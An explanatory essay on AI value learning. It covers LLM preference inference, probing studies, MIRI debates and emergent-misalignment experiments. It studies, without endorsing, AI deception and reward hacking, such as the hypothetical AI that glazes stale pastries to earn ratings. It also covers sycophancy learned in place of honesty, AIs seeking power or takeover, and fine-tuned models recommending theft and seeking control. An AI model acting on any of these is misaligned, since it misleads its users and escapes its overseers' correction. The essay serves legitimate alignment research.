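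These experiments show that an older language model had much of what it needed to infer preferences, but inferred them reliably only when someone gave it the method. Newer models may not need this help.

### The planner that language models assume

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models assume about how people choose. The study used models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, and a record of people's choices between thousands of pairs of gambles.

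When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that paid more on average. People's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48, and GPT-4o's predictions correlated with those choices at 0.61. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational behaviour, which was closer to what the humans had done.

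Liu and colleagues treat the option with the highest average payment as the rational choice. But someone who prefers a certain $5 to an even chance of $11 may simply dislike risk, and a coherent utility function can express this. GPT-4o may therefore have misjudged people's attitudes to risk as well as overestimated their rationality.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models the 47 choices from Jern and colleagues' experiment, and asked them to compare every pair. The results for GPT-4o were:

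| Items and method | Correlation with people's ordering | Correlation with the inverse model (absolute utility) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweets, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Sweets, without it | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Shocks, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Shocks, without it | 0.51 | 0.24 |

Swapping sweets for shocks changes what a choice reveals, as well as the wording. Choosing one sweet over two others suggests a strong liking for it, but choosing one shock over two others suggests only that the person wanted fewer shocks. The scores for shocks could therefore be lower because the problem is harder, as people also found.

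Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ordering for sweets correlated at 0.77 with how improbable each choice was overall, a better fit than with the full inverse model. It may have used surprise as a shortcut. With reasoning, its answers look more like the general relation. The researchers shuffled and reworded the anonymous items so that remembering the original experiment would be little help. But GPT-4o was presumably trained on a lot of economics writing, so it could have been applying a rule that people had written down.

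GPT-4o's 0.97 reflects close agreement with people, which doesn't establish that it judges them well. People also tend to expect others to be more rational than they are, so both could mistake the woman's lapses at the bakery for her tastes.

Newer models may behave differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with experiments from psychology and economics designed to detect human biases. On tasks about preferences, more advanced or larger models responded more like people. On tasks about beliefs, advanced large models often gave rational answers. But these are the models' own responses, and a model can share a human bias without predicting it in others, just as people often fail to predict their own biases in others.

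### Knowing what people care about

A learner can also make progress in learning human values without interpreting anybody's choices. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) trained AI agents to pick actions from written descriptions and rewarded each choice according to how people judged the action. They did this for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness, and compared the agents' judgments of how similar different actions were with people's judgments.

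Agents whose representations were more like people's explored more safely and generalised better. Suppose an agent has learned that people disapprove of lying to a friend. If it represents lying to a colleague as similar, it can avoid that too without trying it first. An agent that groups actions by the length of their descriptions has to learn about each lie separately.

The experiment is about what people value and doesn't test the general relation. The reward comes directly from human judgements, so the agent never has to infer what someone wants from their actions. The experiment does support Wentworth's narrower claim about the inputs to human values, since a learner with the right concepts needs less evidence to learn which of them people care about.

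### Looking inside the model

If a language model has a concept of what another person wants, an internal variable may represent it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for such a variable in open models, using messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The two versions of each message end with the same words, and only the earlier part shows which response the person wants.

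Kwon trained a linear probe on the model's internal activity just before it replied, then tested the probe on new phrasings. In a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right every time, while a classifier that used only the words scored 48%, about chance. The result was the same in six models from four families. When the message only implied the wish, for example by mentioning a portfolio or a birthday present for the sender's mother, the probe was right 87–95% of the time and the word classifier 65%.

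A probe might detect friendliness instead of a wish for recognition, so Kwon varied the two separately. A probe trained on warm messages identified the sender's wish in neutral ones 63–83% of the time. This is above chance, but the drop in accuracy suggests that the model represents the wish somewhat differently in different contexts.

Kwon also intervened on the models, because a probe can find information that a model never uses. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding a related direction to the internal activity raised the share of replies that respected a wish for recognition from 65% to 98%. This direction was nearly at right angles to the one for offering feedback in general, so it didn't simply control whether the model gave criticism. But Kwon had to search for a layer where the intervention worked, and the most obvious way of calculating the direction failed. The probe may therefore not read exactly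 the same variable that changes the replies.

This is good evidence that these models represent something about what a particular person wants, even when the person doesn't state it, but weaker evidence that they have a general concept of wanting. The probe distinguishes two wishes common in human conversation, and a model can learn from text that people who make birthday presents usually hope for praise. The evidence for a general concept would be stronger if a probe trained on these wishes could also identify the goal of a dog or a chess program.

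*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to recover an agent's map of a grid, its distance from the goal and its planned moves. This helps explain how the agent pursues its own goal, but it doesn't show that the agent can recognise a goal in somebody else. If the agent has a natural concept of goals, it might use some of the same internal variables to represent its own goals and those of others. Researchers could test for this overlap.

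### An agent nobody has met

A better test would use an agent whose values a learner couldn't guess from facts about people. De Font-Reaulx points out that Spotify can predict whether someone will like a new band from population data and the person's listening history. This method doesn't require a theory of why people like the music they do, but it would be useless for a listener unlike all the others.

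Researchers could build artificial agents that move around a grid and collect coloured tiles, each with a known reward function and planner. One agent might value red tiles and plan far ahead. Another might value red just as much but stop at any blue tile it passes. The learner would be a network trained only to predict the moves of many such agents, and never trained on human text. It would then observe a new agent with an unfamiliar combination of reward and planner.

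A learner could predict more moves on the same kind of map by copying the agent's habits, so the researchers should change the map so that, for example, the agent must fetch a key to reach the red tile. A learner that understands the agent's goal should predict the detour even if it has never seen this agent fetch a key.

Researchers could also look inside the learner. If it separates values from planners, a probe trained to read the rewards of far-sighted agents should also work on short-sighted ones. And if the researchers replace the internal variable for "values red" with the one for "values green", the learner should predict that the agent will go for green tiles with the same foresight and weaknesses as before. These results would be much stronger evidence of the separation than accurate prediction alone.

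The same test could work for language models if researchers varied the names of the tiles. Calling a tile "cake" or "poison" shouldn't change the inference when the agent can't read. A model that still predicts the agent will like the "cake" tile is using information about people.

Existing language models would be poor subjects for a learner to interpret in this test, because nobody knows their values well enough to check the learner's answers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to infer language models' preferences from their choices in games. It explains that the value of an action can change with the assumptions about planning or about the other player, even when the preferences stay fixed. The researchers therefore have to make the kind of assumptions that the test is supposed to examine.

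If a learner passed the test with the artificial agents, that would be the best experimental support so far for Kosoy's claim. The result would show that a system with no human brain and no human text can discover the relation between agents and values. However, the agents would have a separate reward function and planner because somebody built them that way, and people may not have these as separate parts. Researchers could make the test more realistic by using agents that evolve or learn for themselves, but they would then be less certain what the agents value. For example, an agent trained to collect red tiles might have come to value something else that was usually near the tiles.

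## Whether a system that knows someone's values will act on them

A learner that discovered the relation between agents and values could work out what the woman at the fork wants and still do nothing about it. Training to predict her route favours accurate beliefs about her values, but Bensinger objected that nothing similar makes the learner adopt those values as its own goals. He wasn't sure that naturalness helps with this at all, except that natural concepts tend to be simple and simple goals are easier to instil in a learner.

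A defender of MIRI's view later gave the example of engineers who want an AI to fill the universe with diamond. Suppose the AI ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi instead, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to do that, perhaps because it has worked out what its makers want. It behaves just like an AI that wants diamonds, so training doesn't correct it. Getting the goal partly right doesn't lead the AI to get it fully right either. An AI that has come to like carbon atoms is under no pressure to start wanting diamonds, whereas an AI that can do half of physics has good reason to learn the rest.

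A critic answered that trainers can supply the missing pressure. If an AI has learned never to lie, but not that it may lie to a Nazi, it loses reward whenever that exception comes up, so it learns the exception too. This seems right for conduct that trainers can see and judge. But it doesn't help with the AI whose goal is digits of pi, because that AI makes no visible mistakes.

### Putting the goal in by hand

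Kosoy's plan to write the formula into the design avoids Bensinger's objection, which is about what training produces, but the plan has demanding requirements of its own.

The formula has to be right, and Kosoy's competence score is still a best guess. Matthew Barnett quotes a page on which MIRI's researchers describe a similar target, a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people value. They thought a rule for finding people's values could well be much shorter than the values themselves, which is close to Kosoy's claim. They added that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a rule.

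The AI also needs a component that holds the formula as its goal. A language model is one large network with no component that its designers could label "goal". Kosoy has discussed a different design, in which one part learns a model of the world and another part searches for plans that do well according to that model. The searching part doesn't learn its goal from examples, so it can't learn a goal that only works on the examples. The main risk is then that the world model generalises badly, and in 2022 she didn't think that existing systems generalised well enough.

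The formula then has to connect with a world model made of unlabelled numbers. Kosoy can imagine training a network to predict the world while also satisfying an *ontological hypothesis*, a condition the world's structure must meet for the things designers want to specify to be well defined. For instance, the network would have to represent the woman's street as containing agents. As far as she knew, nobody had done this, though she thought it might not be far off. She worried most that the theory wouldn't be ready in time and that somebody would bungle the implementation.

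### The window

Developers have built today's leading AI systems by training them, so it matters whether training could make a system act on the values it knows. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth hopes that a network that already has a simple representation of human values will use it to score well when developers train the network on human feedback. Feedback is only a proxy for people's values, so the network would be using the values themselves as a proxy for the feedback.

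Training on feedback can make a system act on a person's values only if the feedback is good enough to select "what the person values" over cruder targets, but too noisy to select "what earns approval".

Suppose an AI buys the woman a pastry every evening, and she rates it on sight, before taking a bite. Training could give the AI any of three targets: the biggest pastry (size), the pastry she will enjoy most (value), or the pastry she will rate highest (approval). On 66 evenings out of 100, one pastry meets all three targets. On 30, the biggest pastry is neither the one she would enjoy most nor the one she would rate highest. On the other 4, the best-looking pastry is stale, and she rates it highly but regrets it later.

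Suppose that, given the AI's model of the world, the size target is 10 bits shorter than the value target and the approval target is 20 bits longer, because it has to include how she gives ratings. The learner halves a target's probability for every extra bit. If she presses the wrong button 10% of the time, each rating on which two targets disagree provides an average of about 2.5 bits of evidence for the better predictor. If she presses it 40% of the time, each such rating provides only 0.12 bits on average.

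| Wrong button | Value overtakes size after | Approval overtakes value after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 13 evenings | 197 evenings |
| 40% of the time | 285 evenings | 4,270 evenings |

If the makers stop the training between these two points, they get an AI that tries to buy what she'll enjoy. Noise lengthens this window but also delays its start, and in both rows the second figure is 15 times the first. The window exists only because approval takes longer to describe than value. If the two descriptions were equally long, a single stale pastry would usually put approval ahead, and if approval's were shorter, value would never lead.

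No one could tell from her ratings that the window had closed, because the ratings would go up. At first she would notice only the occasional stale pastry. But once the AI learned to brush old pastries with fresh glaze, it could do so every evening if it aimed at approval, whereas it would have no reason to if it aimed at her enjoyment.

Wentworth expects most kinds of feedback to fail even with little data. He thinks people might find one that works by trying several and keeping the AIs that seem to behave well. This selects for AIs that *appear* to work, and he considers deception, which needn't be intentional, the most likely way for the plan to fail. But if the plan succeeded, the AI would be aiming at a basically correct model of human values and could help design its successors without passing on a growing error.

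### Which target is simpler

The numbers above assumed that approval is the longer target. The January 2026 essay *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* gives reasons to doubt this. It considers a chatbot in which an *actor* proposes replies, a *model* predicts how the user will respond, and a *critic* learns to predict the reward from the model's internal activity. The chatbot sends replies that the critic scores highly, so what the critic has learned is in effect the chatbot's goal.

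To value honesty, the critic would have to compare each reply with what the model believes. The model probably makes that comparison already, because users react badly to statements they can tell are false. But comparing the reply with what the model thinks the user believes is about as simple, and it predicts reward better, since users reward falsehoods they agree with and sometimes punish truths they disagree with. Each time the chatbot says something false without being penalized, training weakens the critic's preference for honesty. The critic therefore learns to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, and its preference for honesty is either lost or never develops.

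The same argument applies to "do what the human wants". The essay takes this to mean what the human would like if they knew all the consequences, and describes it as more complicated than whether the human will like the text. If that is right, there is no window for an AI built this way.

A commenter on the essay argued that natural abstractions might not help. The model converges on them because it has to predict the environment, but the critic has to predict the reward, which is a single number. The critic will probably inherit the model's concepts as inputs, since it has no others, but this doesn't determine which of them it values. Another commenter replied that a single number can carry a lot of information over a whole training run, especially if a capable system assigns it using detailed written criteria. That could make honesty easier to select for, as long as the system can tell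 an honest reply from one that only appears honest.

The essay stresses that current language models don't work like this chatbot. They start by learning from human reasoning, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice. Nobody knows how much of this effect would survive a lot more training by reward.

### What GPT-4 did and didn't settle

Yudkowsky wrote about a genie who is asked to get someone's mother out of a building and does it by throwing her out. GPT-4 understood such requests well. Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they previously had.

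Barnett distinguished three things an AI could do. It could understand human values without telling anyone what it knows, give people a function they can use to learn how good or bad an outcome is, or care about the outcomes itself. He said that MIRI had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about outcomes. He argued that MIRI had also expected the usable function to be hard to get, and that GPT-4 was already most of the way to judging outcomes as well as an ordinary person.

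Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because they have to be put into the AI's preferences. Putting anything there is unreliable, he said, and it becomes more dangerous when the content is large and has to be transferred intact.

Someone following the argument suggested that the disagreement was about how long a message has to be to specify human values. In this summary, MIRI holds that human values are a small target that training won't hit by chance, while Barnett holds that they can now be specified very briefly, with a line of code that asks GPT what's good. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. In the notation used earlier, f can be one line long once W contains a system that answers such questions.

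MIRI's side replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what's good is also very short. This is a fair point about description length, because a short description can still pick out a poor judge. Others thought the comparison was unfair to language models, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could share the AI's view of the world and follow its reasoning at every step.

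Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, thought that questions about everyday ethics were the wrong test, since any decent person knows what to do if a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. In his view, designers need a target that stays good when a very capable system pursues it as hard as it can, and he doubted that people could name one directly. An AI could be told to find out what careful people would choose, but small flaws in GPT's model of those people might grow into large errors if the AI relied on that model instead of finding out. Soares thought value learning wasn't very hard if this indirect approach works, which puts him fairly close to Kosoy. He saw most of the difficulty in getting an AI to pursue any chosen target at all.

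Several people questioned whether the line between predicting and preferring is as clear as MIRI supposes. One asked what evidence there was that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Vojta Kovarik was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, but thought the real problem was *robust* caring. This requires that the AI not also care about other things that get in the way, and that its concern carry over to new situations and survive much stronger optimisation. He would be more optimistic if developers could make models that users couldn't trick into misbehaving, even without extra filters on their inputs or outputs.

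Barnett seems right that nobody now needs to list human values by hand, and that a rough but usable judge of them arrived well before superintelligence. But an AI that searches for plans its judge will rate highly has the same incentive as the AI with the glaze, and it will find whatever errors the judge makes. Optimism about an AI's goals therefore has to rest on how training shapes its conduct.

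### How much error a goal can tolerate

Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote his essay on alien motivations, gives one reason to expect training to do better than Bensinger feared. Natural selection couldn't have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because for nearly all of human history nobody had the concept. Language models, by contrast, learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean very early, before most of the training that shapes their conduct. Knowing a concept doesn't make a system care about it, but Carlsmith thinks it makes the concept more likely to become part of the system's motives. A participant in the 2022 discussion had similarly suggested that if a method for setting an AI's goals works by finding a concept in its world model, natural concepts have an advantage beyond simplicity, because they are already in that model.

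Carlsmith still finds it quite plausible that current AIs have strange motives. He is less worried about this than Yudkowsky and Soares because he wants a different kind of AI. They fear a system that pursues long-term outcomes with slightly wrong values and optimises until nothing people care about is left. He agrees this would be a disaster and thinks even an AI with perfect long-term values would probably take over the world. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely and refuse to seize power because of the kind of act it is, much as an honest person refuses to lie even when a lie would prevent several other lies. Image classifiers recognise cats in a slightly inhuman way but are still reliable enough to use, and an AI's refusals might likewise be slightly inhuman but reliable enough.

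This weakens premise 5, which makes it easier to satisfy. Kosoy's AI, which would maximise the utility function it inferred for the woman, is closer to the kind that Carlsmith wants to avoid. His alternative also has a problem when someone asks an AI to achieve something ambitious over several years. The task gives the AI a reason to gain power, and its refusals rule out some ways of doing so, so it may look for a way that they don't cover. An AI that won't lie, for example, might find a way to take control without lying. Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down such opportunities.

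### One kind of bad advice

An accidental discovery gives some direct evidence about which concepts a model will act on after training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write computer code with security flaws. The models began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. Owain Evans, who led the team, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that the models suggested stealing cargo from ships, invited Hitler's cabinet to an imaginary dinner party, and wrote a story about going back in time to kill Einstein in his crib.

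*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers trained the model on risky financial advice, then tried to repair it by adding a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty, which they had extracted from the model before this training. They tested two ways of adding the pattern.

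| | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After risky financial advice | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| With honesty added, first method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| With honesty added, second method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Since the old pattern still worked, the bad training apparently left the model's representation of honesty unchanged and mainly changed how much the model acted on it. This is among the clearest separations anyone has measured in a language model between knowing a value and acting on it. But the repair was only partial, so the training had also changed something other than honesty.

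A narrow rule, such as "give risky advice about money", would have fitted the training examples just as well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn one such set of examples equally well with less damage to its other conduct. They found no strong case of this. They could also partly predict how badly a model would answer particular questions after training by examining its internal activity on those questions beforehand. Both results suggest that what a model already contains has a large effect on what it learns from new examples.

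Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have predicted the original result. In a post that John Clark (2025) passed on to a mailing list, he called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good things were getting tangled together "as a central preference vector". Trainers who got one part of good behaviour right might then get other parts without training for them. The example of diamonds and carbon atoms was supposed to show that this kind of pull doesn't exist. On the website of the book he wrote with Soares, the page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* counts the result as a positive update, "albeit a minor one", and as a sign that fairly weak AIs may be more useful than expected.

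The same result is alarming when applied to mistakes in training data. Evans's team got broadly unpleasant models by making only small changes to the data. The woman rewarded the AI for a stale pastry on four evenings out of a hundred. The AI might learn a narrow lesson about pastries from this, or it might learn that fooling people is fine. Nobody has shown that such a small share of accidental rewards would teach the broader lesson, but the experiments make that possibility harder to dismiss.

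Some also question how central the vector is. One sceptic pointed out that the misalignment that spread from code to conversation was fairly weak, and that stronger misalignment had mostly spread between topics within open-ended advice. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas those trained on bad advice recommend harmful things. A single direction from good to evil wouldn't produce that difference by itself. Researchers also disagree about why the effect occurs, and their explanations are hard to compare because they were tested on different models and data.

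Even so, these experiments count against the strongest version of Bensinger's objection. Training led the models to act on a concept they already had, even though a narrower one would have been enough. But that concept was something like "behave badly", as people write about it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described this as learning to be "performatively evil". None of these experiments tested whether training can lead a model to act on the concept Kosoy needs, "serve what this agent values".

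It is also unclear whether training has a single concept of good to find. In a recent *Dialogue*, one participant argued that the most efficient way to become capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent, and that this makes alignment much easier. The opposing thesis was that neither people nor language models have yet found a natural abstraction of good, and that people's morals work only in situations close to ordinary experience.

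### When "values" drops out of the model

Suppose training succeeds completely. The AI has a simple model of the woman, with separate parts for her beliefs, habits and values, and it aims at whatever the values part contains. As it learns more about how her mind works, it builds a better model that has cravings, enjoyment, things she says she wants, and things she would endorse after a week's thought, but no part called "values". The AI's goal referred to a part of the old model, so the AI has to decide what the goal refers to now.

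Similarly, in 1863 the chemist Alexis Damour showed that the name "jade" covered two different minerals. A jeweller with a standing order for jade could ask the customer which one she wanted, and a wrong guess didn't matter much.

If the AI simply chose whichever new part best reproduced the old part's predictions, it could make a serious mistake for the woman. The AI used the old part because it predicted what she buys, and her cravings may predict that better than her considered judgement does. The AI would then serve her cravings, even though its goal had worked well for years and nobody had changed it. If it asked her instead, it would still need to know whether to follow her first answer or the one she would give after a week.

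The problem has another source besides finer models. *What Values May an AI Learn?* points out that helpfulness is mainly a property of actions. A much more capable AI might come to rank entire futures instead, and it isn't clear what helpfulness would then mean. An AI might even help people by changing their minds until they were easier to help.

Kosoy's approach has an advantage here because her formula scores the whole program that the woman's brain is running and doesn't refer to any part of a mind. A more detailed model of the woman's brain should only make it clearer which program that is. But it wouldn't break the ties the formula leaves, because knowing more about her cravings doesn't change the score if the program's behaviour stays the same.

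Another suggestion, from a discussion of the same series of essays, builds on the preferences people already have about how others model them. Many would not want an AI to understand them so finely that it could steer them anywhere. The AI could respect this by reverting to an earlier version of itself with a coarser model, in which "her values" still meant something. It would have to notice in time that its goal was about to lose its meaning, which the person who made the suggestion thought would be hard.
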